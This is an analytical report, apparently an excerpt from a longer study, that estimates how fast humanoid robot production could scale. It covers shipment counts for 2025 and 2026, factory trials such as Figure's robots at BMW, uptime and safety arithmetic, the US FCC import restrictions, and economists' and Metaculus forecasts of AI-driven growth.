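Extending the present trend would give a misleading forecast of humanoid production. If output kept doubling every six months, makers would build about 75 million humanoids in 2031, nearly the number of cars the world now makes in a year. Denain and Rivière distrust the trend because it starts from a tiny base and because most buyers have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, which are limited markets. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, similarly finds that Chinese production is running ahead of proven demand, and that makers have yet to show that the robots are reliable and cheap enough for production on this scale to be profitable.

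The trend is still some evidence about future production. Humanoid output has grown faster than that of many products at a similar stage, without much investment in automated production lines. If the robots become useful, such investment could keep growth high.

In their main scenario, Denain and Rivière assume that growth in humanoid production slows to a doubling every nine months and that output reaches about 200,000 robots a year by the end of 2027. Demand then jumps because robots can now do most manual work. If growth speeds up by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2, as in the closest historical cases, yearly output reaches 10 to 30 million by the end of 2030.

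Their count of factories and parts gives lower figures, because companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity. That leaves only about two years of fast production:

| Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | How likely Denain and Rivière think it is |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if reducer output grows fast and factories open on schedule |
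| More than 15 million | Only if things go unusually well, probably with simple hands |

These ranges depend largely on the supply of reducers. Under suppliers' existing plans, reducer output would reach about twice today's level by 2028 and four times by 2030, which Denain and Rivière think would be enough for 1.5 to 3 million robots. The lowest range therefore requires little more than suppliers carrying out those plans. A tenfold to thirtyfold increase in output, which they consider plausible after a demand shock, would be enough for 5 to 15 million.

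Other machines could spread faster than humanoids. The same study's central estimate for four-legged robots is 8 to 15 million a year. It also treats 300 to 500 million drones as ambitious but physically possible. Firms that couldn't get humanoids could use these machines for inspection and delivery, although few of the machines could stack shelves or install a sink.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

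The estimates differ partly because Todd allows up to five years and the Epoch study allows three. If makers were building 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 and then tripled or quadrupled output each year, they would be building 90 to 160 million a year by the end of 2032. Even that remarkable growth would bring annual output to only about a tenth of a billion.

Most of the remaining gap comes from measuring car factories by weight instead of floor space. Todd uses weight and gets about nine robots from the capacity that now makes one car, even after his allowance for losses, while Denain and Rivière's floor-space densities give about 0.9. The factories that make 90 million cars a year would have about 900 million square feet of floor at 0.1 cars per square foot. That space would produce about 80 million humanoids a year at 0.09 robots per square foot.

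Floor space seems the better measure, because a plant's output depends on how many operations its workers and machines can complete, and a robot has many small parts in a small body. Several readers of Todd's estimate similarly objected that robots have many more motors and joints per kilogram than cars. But the figure for robots is based on a target for one young factory. A mature plant might fit several robot lines in the space of one car line, which would narrow the gap.

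Parts widen it again, because a billion simple humanoids a year would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times present output, and car makers can't supply those by emptying their existing plants. Batteries look plentiful, but they would become scarce too. If each robot had a 2-kilowatt-hour battery, enough to run it for almost seven hours at Todd's 0.3 kilowatts, a billion robots would use as much battery capacity as the world now makes in a year.

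Todd warned that an input such as a particular sensor might limit production. A reader replied that the factory itself is rarely the bottleneck. Car plants depend on surrounding suppliers that take up whole regions, and a storm or a missing chip can stop production. The reader compared humanoid robots to medical robots and chipmaking machines, which skilled workers largely build by hand, and added that each robot would also need calibration and a trial run. The reader expected the move from the laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

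That argument seems too pessimistic for simple humanoids. Chinese firms already make tens of thousands of four-legged robots a year, which use many of the same kinds of parts. The argument is more persuasive for robots with complex hands, because no large industry makes the tiny reducers those hands need.

People would still want cars, so some car factories might not be converted to build robots. Converting only half of them would halve the production estimate, a smaller effect than errors in the assumptions about parts or floor space, which can change it tenfold.

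### How much work ten million robots could do

Neither estimate includes the number of human workers the robots would equal, but it can be calculated. A robot that works 8,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year has about two hours a day for charging and repairs. At human speed, 10 million such robots would do 80 billion hours of work a year, as much as 40 million full-time workers at about 2,000 hours each.

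The 2,000-hour year is a fair average. The International Labour Organization (ILO) put the typical working week before the pandemic at 43.9 hours, or about 2,000 hours over 46 weeks, according to The Star's *Half the world's workforce works too much or too little* (2023). The ILO projects that 186 million people, or 4.9 per cent of the labour force, will be unemployed this year (UN News, 2026). That implies a labour force of 3.8 billion, of whom about 3.6 billion have jobs. Ten million robots would therefore add about 1.1 per cent to the world's labour.

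Early robots would probably do less. HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα* reports that Chinese humanoids still fall well short of human speed and reliability. At half speed and for half the hours, each robot would do the work of one person instead of four:

| Robots at work | Worker-equivalents at human speed, 8,000 hours | Share of world employment | Worker-equivalents at half speed, 4,000 hours | Share of world employment |
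|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 2 million | 0.06% | 500,000 | 0.01% |
| 3 million | 12 million | 0.3% | 3 million | 0.08% |
| 10 million | 40 million | 1.1% | 10 million | 0.3% |
| 1 billion | 4 billion | 111% | 1 billion | 28% |

The robots built in a single year at Todd's rate could do more work than everyone now employed, while those built in a year at the upper end of Epoch's plausible range would add about as much labour as the world's workforce normally gains in a year or so, growing at 1 per cent.

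If each robot lasted three years, steady production of 10 million a year would keep 30 million at work. They would do the work of 120 million people if they worked at human speed, or 30 million at the lower rate. That is between 0.8 and 3.3 per cent of world employment.

How much this would raise output depends on how scarce physical work is. Suppose half the world's workers do physical work, and cognitive AI has become so plentiful that only physical work limits output. An extra 40 million workers would then raise output by about 2 per cent. The world economy normally grows by a few per cent a year, so the increase would be noticeable but far short of explosive growth.

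The effect would be much larger in a country that bought most of the robots, since forty million worker-equivalents is about a quarter of US employment. Buyers in rich countries, where wages are higher, would also have the strongest reason to pay for them. UN News reports that nearly 300 million workers earn less than $3 a day, or under 40 cents an hour over an eight-hour day. Even at Todd's figure of 80 cents an hour, a robot would cost more than that.

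### Robots that build robots

Capable robots could eventually speed up their own production. Denain and Rivière expect that, after the first few waves, robots will help build factories, make parts and record training data for later models.

Replacing the people who assemble robots with robots would make little difference at first, because assembly takes little labour and robot makers could easily hire enough people for the first 20 plants. If 120,000 people can build 10 million robots a year, each robot takes 24 hours of labour to assemble. A robot working around the clock at human speed could do that in a day. Even with the staff that Agility plans for RoboFab, assembly takes about 170 hours, or one week of a robot's time.

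Robots would help more in the industries that build and supply those plants. They could work nights on building sites, run reducer factories without a break and make the presses and machine tools that the next factories need. Much of the work of setting up a new production line would still have to happen in sequence, since engineers can't test a machine before it arrives.

If demand jumps at the end of 2027, millions of robots won't start work until 2029 and 2030, so the feedback would probably become noticeable around 2030 or soon after. It would come earlier if companies sent their first robots to parts suppliers instead of selling them to the highest bidder.

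By then, robots would also be needed as workers. Making a billion humanoids a year would take 2,000 very large plants at Epoch's density. Building the plants would take 4 million people and running them up to 12 million, not counting suppliers' workers. Three million robots working around the clock at human speed could do the work of those 12 million people.

Todd guesses that AI far more capable than people, together with robots that build day and night, could make the build-up 2 to 10 times faster than history suggests. That would cut his 17 years of yearly doublings to between 2 and 8 years. He gives no calculation for this, and better planning can only partly ease the limits set by reducers and building sites. Forethought also expects robot technology to improve more slowly than AI, doubling in efficiency perhaps every one to four years.

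On a more cautious path, output would reach 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and then double every year, roughly the pace Binder calculates for a whole economy that copies itself. Makers would have built 100 million robots by around the end of 2033 and a billion by early 2037, six and nine years after demand jumped. Even this is faster than some informed observers expect. One participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a discussion of how soon AI could run an economy by itself, thought it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

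## Robots at work in 2025 and 2026: what deployment shows

Estimates of how fast robot production could grow start from about 16,000 humanoids made in 2025. Other counts for that year range from 7,000 to about 17,000, and counts for the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 to more than 40,000. Output is growing fast, but shipments are a poor measure of how much work humanoids do, because most buyers have so far wanted them for shows, research or collecting training data.

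### How many humanoids there are

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, has the lowest figure for 2025. It counted about 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional service use, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. To be counted, a robot must look like a person and work autonomously in surroundings designed for people, but it doesn't need legs. The figure excludes consumer and military robots, and the Federation classifies medical robots separately.

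Market researchers estimate about twice as many. *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) cites the research firm Omdia's estimate of roughly 13,000 shipped. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) gives 16,000 installed, which matches Denain and Rivière's production figure.

Unsold robots explain little of this gap. Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and sold 5,215, according to its listing prospectus, quoted in Liao (2026), *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. Its sales were only 9 per cent below its production. AgiBot shipped another 5,168 by Omdia's estimate, so the two companies together shipped about 10,700, well above the Federation's worldwide total. Some of those robots presumably went to buyers outside the Federation's categories.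 The Federation was also collecting humanoid figures from suppliers and national associations for the first time, so those figures may be incomplete.

Counts also differ in whether they include robots that a company keeps for its own use. These robots can count as installed, but a Morgan Stanley forecast described by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) excludes them, along with prototypes and pre-order trials.

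Market research firms give fairly similar counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000, and Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, reports a count of nearly 25,000 by the research firm IDC. Counterpoint counted about 2,400 more robots from AgiBot and Unitree, the two biggest makers, than Smart Analytics Global did, which explains most of the gap between those two firms. They therefore disagree mainly about how many robots well-known companies shipped, and much less about small makers that one of them might have missed.

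Two Chinese industry bodies published much higher figures for Chinese makers alone. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance claims over 30,000 shipments (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026), and the Committee of 100 claims over 40,000 (Global Times, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). Liao notes that the committee did not disclose how it counted.

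By Counterpoint's figures, AgiBot and Unitree together shipped about 16,700 humanoids. Other Chinese makers would have had to ship more than 23,000 to reach the committee's figure of 40,000, but Counterpoint's total leaves only about 5,000 for all other makers worldwide. China has more than 140 manufacturers, so the higher number isn't impossible. But the committee may also have counted trial units or very cheap small models that market researchers leave out.

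In the third quarter of 2026, the latest with figures, Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipments, bringing the year's total to over 38,000 by the end of September, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Shipments had averaged about 11,000 a quarter in the first half of the year, so they were doubling roughly every eight months. That is slower than the six months Denain and Rivière found for recent years but close to the nine months they assumed up to the end of 2027. If shipments kept doubling every nine months, they would reach a yearly rate of about 230,000 by then, slightly above the 200,000 in the main Epoch scenario.

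Ordinary industrial robots, mostly mechanical arms, still far outnumber humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports more than 600,000 installations in 2025 and a working stock of 5 million. The stock has more than doubled in seven years, or grown by at least 10 per cent a year on average. China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59 per cent. The 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026 roughly equalled the number of industrial robots US factories installed in all of 2025.

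### What buyers use them for

Counterpoint Research divides shipments in the first half of 2026 by use. The numbers of robots follow from its shares and its total of 22,000:

| Use | Share of shipments | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, performance, data production and research | over 60% | over 13,000 |
| Service and guidance | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehouses and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

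About 4,000 robots therefore went to factories and warehouses, many of them for trials. Susanne Bieller, the Federation's secretary general, told Reuters that carmakers were running pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of humanoids in their plants. She also said many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work, because research institutions had bought them or companies were using them to generate training data.

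IDC (2026) found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours accounted for more than 85 per cent of deployments. This seems to conflict with a figure from the founder of Smart Analytics Global, whom WAM quotes as saying that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 per cent of shipments. The word "commercial" may account for much of the difference, because a company that rents out dancing robots is a commercial customer even though its robots don't replace warehouse workers. An ninh Thủ đô, a Vietnamese newspaper, also cites the 70 per cent figure but adds that relatively few of the robots do work of economic value.

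Humanoids were probably used in entertainment before factories because robots learn to walk and balance in simulation much better than they learn to handle objects. A robot guide's mistakes in a theme park are also less disruptive than mistakes that stop a production line. ITHome reports that AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in Chimelong's parks in China by the end of the year.

Shops are a harder test for robots. Galbot, another Chinese company, works with the delivery firm Meituan on pharmacies where robots handle the stock. The project has moved from trials to daily operation. ITHome notes that staying open around the clock with constantly changing stock exposes reliability problems that laboratory benchmarks miss.

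Factory use has grown more slowly than some forecasters expected. In January, Counterpoint Research predicted that logistics, manufacturing and car making would account for 72 per cent of installations in 2027. Their share in the first half of 2026 was about 18 per cent. In December, one of the firm's directors told ITHome that factory and warehouse deployments were still proofs of concept and he expected clearer growth in the first half of 2027.

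### Figure's robots at BMW

The American company Figure AI ran one of the longest factory trials at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where its robots placed sheet-metal parts in a fixture for welding. The job needs accuracy to within millimetres, according to BimmerLife's *Humanoid Robot Figure 02 Flexes Upgrades at BMW Plant Spartanburg* (2024). According to Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robots worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday in an 11-month deployment. They ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars.

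The totals come to 72 parts an hour (one every 50 seconds), 720 per ten-hour shift, and three per car. In late 2024, Figure's chief executive had spoken of up to 1,000 placements a day, so average output was lower than the best days he described. The deployment was still useful evidence because the robots worked on an active production line rather than in a demonstration.

Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that two robots took part. Together they worked only about 1,250 hours, roughly what one full-time employee works in seven and a half months. A single workstation running ten hours every weekday for 11 months would have logged about 2,400 hours, nearly twice as many, though testing took up part of that time. At the $20 an hour that a US manual worker earns, 1,250 hours of labour would cost $25,000.

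Figure needed experience in a real factory, and BMW needed to find out whether humanoids could do the work. Saving $25,000 could not have been either company's reason for running the trial. BMW Group had already run a trial of several weeks in 2024. The next one, with the newer Figure 03 robot, is in logistics, according to AutoInformed. The new model has wireless charging, softer parts for safety, and cameras and touch sensors in its hands. The touch sensors slightly support Brooks's argument that robots can't learn fine handling without a sense of touch.

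Counts of parts loaded and hours run don't show how often a robot dropped a part or needed a person's help, which matters as much as speed. A robot that misplaced 1 per cent of its parts would make about seven mistakes in each ten-hour shift. If each mistake stopped the line for two minutes, the plant would lose about 14 minutes of production per shift, which could cost far more than the robot saved. The same error rate would cost much less if a person could fix the part without stopping the line.

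Sheet-metal loading is also a poor test of how well a humanoid handles varied work, because the parts arrive in a known place and go into the same fixture every time. Conventional industrial robots do similar jobs, and a factory could probably automate this one with an arm and a purpose-built gripper. The humanoid would be worth more if the plant could move it to a different job the next day without months of preparation.

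### Humanoids in electronics factories

AgiBot's G2 is in use at the Chinese electronics manufacturer Longcheer and at Joyson, which makes car components. According to ITHome, the G2 loads and unloads machines and does assembly work there. Counterpoint Research describes groups of robots on production lines rather than single robots. Neither source reports the robots' hours, speed or error rates, or how much human help they get. ITHome says the robots' contribution to productivity is rising steadily, but it gives no figures for comparing them with the people working alongside them.

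Other Chinese makers are also testing robots in factories. Liao reports that teams of UBTECH's Walker S robots have moved, sorted, assembled and inspected parts on trial lines. UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, including related services, and has since raised its 2026 target for the Walker S from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. Meeting that target would mean more than fourfold growth in a year, while Counterpoint Research expects the humanoid market to roughly triple. Repeat orders would be better evidence that the robots are useful, since a company may buy one batch as an experiment but is unlikely to buy a second if the first failed.

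Some of the largest savings come from robots that aren't humanoid. Robot++, a Chinese company, makes robots that cling to steel walls with magnets. One of its engineers told Global Times that workers need scaffolding and 15 days to a month to inspect a large spherical tank, while the robots grind and inspect it in four days without scaffolding. A humanoid would need the scaffolding too. The company sells one model with a humanoid upper body on a climbing base, where arms that can change tools are useful but legs aren't.

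### Stoppages, batteries and falls

A machine's uptime is the share of its scheduled hours in which it actually works. If it runs for an average time M between failures and takes an average time R to repair, then

uptime = M/(M + R)

A robot with 99 per cent uptime and a schedule of 8,000 hours a year, about 670 a month, is out of action for nearly seven hours each month. If a technician on site can repair it in an hour, it must run for 99 hours between failures to reach 99 per cent. If repairs take eight hours because a specialist has to travel, it must run for 792 hours.

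The problem grows when every robot on a line depends on the others. If any one stoppage halts the line and failures are independent, uptime for n robots is the uptime of one robot to the power n:

| Robots in sequence | Line uptime if each robot has 99% | Line uptime if each robot has 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

Factories reduce these losses by storing some parts between stations, so that one stoppage doesn't spread immediately, and by keeping spare robots. Both cost money and take up floor space. People are good at recovering from such problems. A worker who drops a part picks it up, and a colleague can cover for someone who is ill. A humanoid that could do the same could work with less reliable hardware, and AI that can learn any job should be much better at this than current systems.

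Human help reduces the savings as well. If each robot works at half human speed and needs a person's attention for six minutes an hour, one attendant can look after at most ten robots. Those ten do the work of five people, so the net saving is four workers. If the robots worked at full speed and needed help for only one minute an hour, one attendant could look after up to 60.

Batteries limit how many hours a robot can work. A robot that ran for four hours and then charged for one could work about 7,000 hours a year, even if it never broke down, instead of the 8,000 in the earlier estimate of worker-equivalents. Working at human speed, it would then do the work of 3.5 full-time employees instead of four. A factory would need five robots to keep four workstations running around the clock. Swappable batteries or a cable at a fixed workstation would avoid most of this loss, so charging is likely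 to be a smaller obstacle than breakdowns.

Falls are harder to deal with. A factory can make a mechanical arm fairly safe by fencing it off and cutting its power if somebody enters, but a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power. If the robot weighs 80 kilograms and its centre of mass is 90 centimetres above the floor, the fall releases about 700 joules (80 × 9.8 × 0.9), as much as a 10-kilogram sack dropped from seven metres. The robot therefore has to lower itself before it switches off, which it can do only if its motors and computer still work.

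Safety managers could keep people two metres away from each robot, but each robot would then need about 13 square metres of floor to itself. This would also remove much of the benefit of a human shape, because the robot could not work in an ordinary aisle or next to a colleague. A wheeled base with a low centre of mass avoids most of the danger on flat floors, which may be one reason several makers offer wheeled models for factories.

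Setting up a robot on a production line is expensive mainly the first time. Figure says it delivered robots to BMW within six months of first switching on the model and had them in full daily operation within ten, which suggests about four months of work at the plant. Suppose such work costs $100,000 for one workstation, and the robot replaces one worker earning $40,000 a year. The setup alone would take two and a half years to pay back. If the company could copy the same setup to 100 identical workstations, the cost would be $1,000 each, which would take about nine days to pay back. Small firms with varied work have few identical workstations, so they would gain most from robots that need no special setup.

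Renting moves some of the risk to the manufacturer, because a customer who pays by the hour for work done doesn't have to guess how long the robot will last. The manufacturer may also learn more about failures from robots it still owns than from robots it has sold. Counterpoint Research reports that Unitree and AgiBot already rent out robots, mainly for live performances and automated shops.

### Government policy

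An ninh Thủ đô attributes the lead of China's humanoid makers to strong state support, plentiful investment and large-scale manufacturing. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, says in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) that the industry at first relied on demonstration orders and pilot projects with policy backing, and is now moving towards ordinary commercial customers. Early shipments were therefore partly a result of policy, which makes them weaker evidence of what firms would buy without government support.

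Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories* (2026) reports that Chinese regulators slowed a rush of humanoid makers to sell shares to the public. Unitree still listed in Shanghai. Fewer listings could keep money from going to companies with no working product, but they could also deny funds to a maker that wanted to build a factory before demand was certain.

The United States has restricted imports of advanced robots. On 28 July 2026 its telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. Equipment on the list can't get the FCC authorisation that most electronic devices need before a company can import or sell them. The order, *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), cites the danger of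 relying on foreign suppliers and the possibility that hostile governments could take control of the robots remotely or use them to spy on Americans.

The measure covers mobile robots from every foreign country, though press reports often described it as a ban on Chinese robots. It applies only to new models, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). Shops can still import and sell models that are already authorised, owners can keep their robots, and federal agencies can buy any robots they choose. The Department of War can exempt a model or a class of models. The Standard's *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots, to protect US AI buildout* reports that unnamed sources expected the FCC to exempt many non-Chinese suppliers, and that the FCC can withdraw existing authorisations.

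The definition of "foreign" could affect American makers too. According to Conventus Law, a robot counts as foreign unless it qualifies as a "domestic end product" under the government's Buy American rules. Under those rules, the origin of the components matters as well as the place of final assembly. A humanoid assembled in Texas mostly from Chinese reducers, motors and sensors might therefore need an exemption.

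So far the measure has probably had little effect on world production. *China's humanoid robots have been taking over the global market* (Liu, 2026) reports that the United States was the largest overseas market for Chinese humanoids in 2025, but it quotes an Omdia analyst who expected a "minimal" overall impact because many Chinese makers were looking to Europe. Counterpoint's count rose the following quarter, which fits his view, although existing models could still be sold despite the measure.

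The US ban on Chinese humanoids would have a much larger effect once robots could replace workers. Chinese companies made about 90 per cent of the humanoids shipped in 2025, and American capacity is small. Korea JoongAng Daily's *With Chinese humanoid robots banned from U.S., can Atlas chart a path* reports that Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, plans to be able to make 30,000 robots a year in the United States by 2028, and that Tesla is converting two car lines in California to make Optimus. At human speed and 8,000 hours a year, 30,000 robots would do the work of 120,000 people, less than 0.1 per cent of US employment. Keeping the ban would then mean giving up a lot of output, so the government would be under strong pressure to grant exemptions. It might still refuse if it feared that a rival could switch off millions of its robot workers.

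### What earlier robots did to productivity and jobs

*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 to measure the effects of earlier industrial robots. It estimated that greater use of robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or roughly 5 per cent over the whole period. It found no significant fall in total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of it declined.

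Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, found clearer losses when they compared local labour markets in the United States. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. The two results needn't conflict, because they come from different countries and different comparisons. A robot can eliminate jobs in the town where a factory installs it, while lower prices create jobs elsewhere.

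These studies suggest that robots can change an economy, but not always quickly. But the robots in them each repeated a few programmed movements, mainly in industries such as car making. People who lost their jobs could look for work that robots couldn't do. If robots could learn most manual jobs, finding such work would be much harder, and the gains in output would not be confined to a few industries.

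### Robots that no longer need training data

If AI were no longer limited by data, companies would not need fleets of humanoids to record demonstrations, which is one of the main reasons people now buy them. Some of those robots could be put to work instead, and the same factories could make robots for paying customers. Preparing for each new task, which now takes months, should also become faster, although someone would still have to install chargers, check workplace safety and arrange repairs.

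Weak demand from factories today is therefore a poor guide to demand after the physical threshold, just as early tractor sales were a poor guide to demand for tractors that could replace a horse. The rise in shipments is more relevant to supply. Manufacturers have expanded to a rate of about 64,000 robots a year while few of their customers could use them profitably, so they would probably expand faster if the robots could do most jobs.

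Durability is the largest unknown that better AI alone would not settle. The estimates of cost and output in the previous section assume that a humanoid works around 8,000 hours a year for three years, or 24,000 hours in total. Figure's two robots at BMW together ran for about a twentieth of that. Even a robot that never stopped would need 2.7 years to reach 24,000 hours, so a manufacturer that expanded quickly would have to build millions before any had run that long. Engineers can test single joints at higher loads to find weak parts sooner, but these tests may miss problems that appear only in a complete robot. If the robots wore out after one year instead of three, steady production of 10 million a year would keep 10 million at work instead of 30 million.

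## Surveys and forecasts: what experts, markets and scenario writers expect

Most forecasts about advanced AI are about when it will arrive. Fewer cover what the economy would do afterwards, and most of those are for far slower growth than Binder's doubling times imply. Economists asked to suppose that AI overtakes people at most cognitive and physical work by 2030 expect US GDP to grow by about 3.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s, which would double it in about 20 years.

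### What economists expect if AI advances rapidly

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI at companies or policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments), and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants about eight hours to complete.

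Respondents read three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, it outperforms any freelance software engineer or paralegal, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today, so this scenario comes close to passing both capability thresholds. Economists gave it a 14 per cent chance on average. The scenario describes what AI can do, and respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly firms would use it.

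These are the median forecasts of yearly US GDP growth in the rapid scenario:

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | Typical 80% range for 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Economists' median growth forecast was 2.5 per cent for both periods when they assumed no particular scenario. They therefore expect AI that surpasses people at most work to add about one percentage point in the long run. That would be a big change for a rich country, but US growth averaged about 4 per cent a year from 1951 to 1973. A few AI experts forecast growth well above 10 per cent, though no group's median was close to the 30 per cent that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive.

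In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected 55 per cent of US adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62 per cent now. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI and most of the rest to an ageing population. Respondents were very unsure, with a typical 80 per cent range of 45.5 to 61 per cent. Unemployment would rise only to 6 per cent, partly because people who have stopped looking for work don't count as unemployed.

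The forecasts of employment by type of work suggest what economists expect robots to do. In the rapid scenario, the share of the labour force in skilled trades and industrial jobs falls from 13 to 8 per cent by 2050, while the share in care and other services rises from 46 to 57 per cent. With so many people in services, physical output could grow very fast even if GDP grew by 3.5 per cent, but the survey did not ask about physical output.

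### Why the growth forecasts are so low

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists the main reasons respondents gave in writing for their forecasts. Many economists pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned ageing populations and trade wars, or said that power stations, data centres and robot factories take many years to build.

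Construction takes time, which is a good reason to expect modest growth in 2030 but a poor reason to expect it in the late 2040s. By then, in this scenario, AI will have been able to do most work for at least 15 years. Even observers who expect robot production to grow slowly think there could be 100 million or more useful robots by that time.

Slow adoption could last that long, and some respondents seem to expect it to. When asked what share of working hours would involve help from generative AI in 2050 in the rapid scenario, the median economist answered 62 per cent and the median superforecaster 33 per cent. The superforecaster's answer implies that two-thirds of working hours would still involve no such help two decades after AI had overtaken people at most tasks.

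Several economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. But that record is weak evidence about an economy that can build its own workers. The record is more relevant if people must still do some essential tasks, which the scenario allows, since its AI surpasses people at "most" tasks rather than all.

Economists disagree more about the effects of advanced AI than about how soon it will arrive, according to Karger and colleagues. An earlier analysis by the economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite. In the study by Karger and colleagues, a quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7 per cent or less, and a quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, that difference in probability changes expected growth by only 0.13 points. The economists' forecasts of growth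 within the rapid scenario differ by much more, which helps to explain why the study found more disagreement about effects than about timing.

The sample may not represent economists or AI experts in general. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3 per cent) completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists in the final sample came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. The researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and continent, but this can't correct for any difference in outlook between people willing to spend a day on the survey and those who declined.

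### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and when all human labour could be fully automated. Sarma and colleagues report median dates of 2047 and 2116. The 69-year gap appears to show that AI researchers expect a very slow transition.

Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the time it takes to put AI to use. But the questionnaire told respondents to ignore adoption and consider what would be feasible, for both jobs and tasks. Since jobs consist of tasks, machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job, so the two dates should be almost the same.

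The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Respondents asked about "tasks" may think of separate problems that AI could learn one at a time, while those asked about "occupations" may picture a surgeon or a plumber dealing with whatever comes up in a day. Sarma and colleagues note that asking about the same milestone in different ways moved the answers by 10 to 15 years. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for AI doing every task moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, which suggests that few respondents had a firm view of the second. The 69-year gap is therefore poor evidence of how long an economy would take to reorganise.

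### Forecasts about robots on Metaculus

More specific forecasts come from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and build up a track record. Denain and Rivière released a set of questions about robots there to accompany their study of production in April 2026. The page *Questions by exmateriae* on Metaculus showed these forecasts in mid-October:

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters |
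|---|---|---|
| When can commercially available robots build IKEA furniture on their own? | November 2029 | 32 |
| When can they build a personal computer on their own? | February 2030 | 23 |
| When can general-purpose robots build a small house on their own? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 60% | 21 |
| What share of high-precision reducers will Chinese makers ship by the end of 2030? | 67% | 11 |
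| How many robotics companies will reach a value of over $100 billion before 2032? | 5.3 | 15 |
| How many of the set criteria for wide household use will robots meet in the US before 2033? | 3.7 | 18 |
| What is the most drone deliveries in any year before 2031? | 500 million | 12 |
| Will an army deploy 5,000 four-legged robots in an active conflict zone before 2031? | 40% | 62 |
| Will Russia or Ukraine deploy a million ground robots in one year before 2031? | 25% | 40 |

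The house-building question is the most relevant to a fast build-up, because Binder's growth rates require machines to do all construction work. If robots first build a small house in 2032, they will probably need more time before they can build factories without help. But construction firms could use robots for parts of the job much sooner.

A $500 billion manufacturing project would be about 40 times as large as this year's investment in humanoid companies. If forecasters are right that such a project is more likely than not, large sums could be invested well before robots can do most jobs, which would shorten the delay once they can. But the money might go mostly to robot arms, drones or driverless vehicles rather than humanoids.

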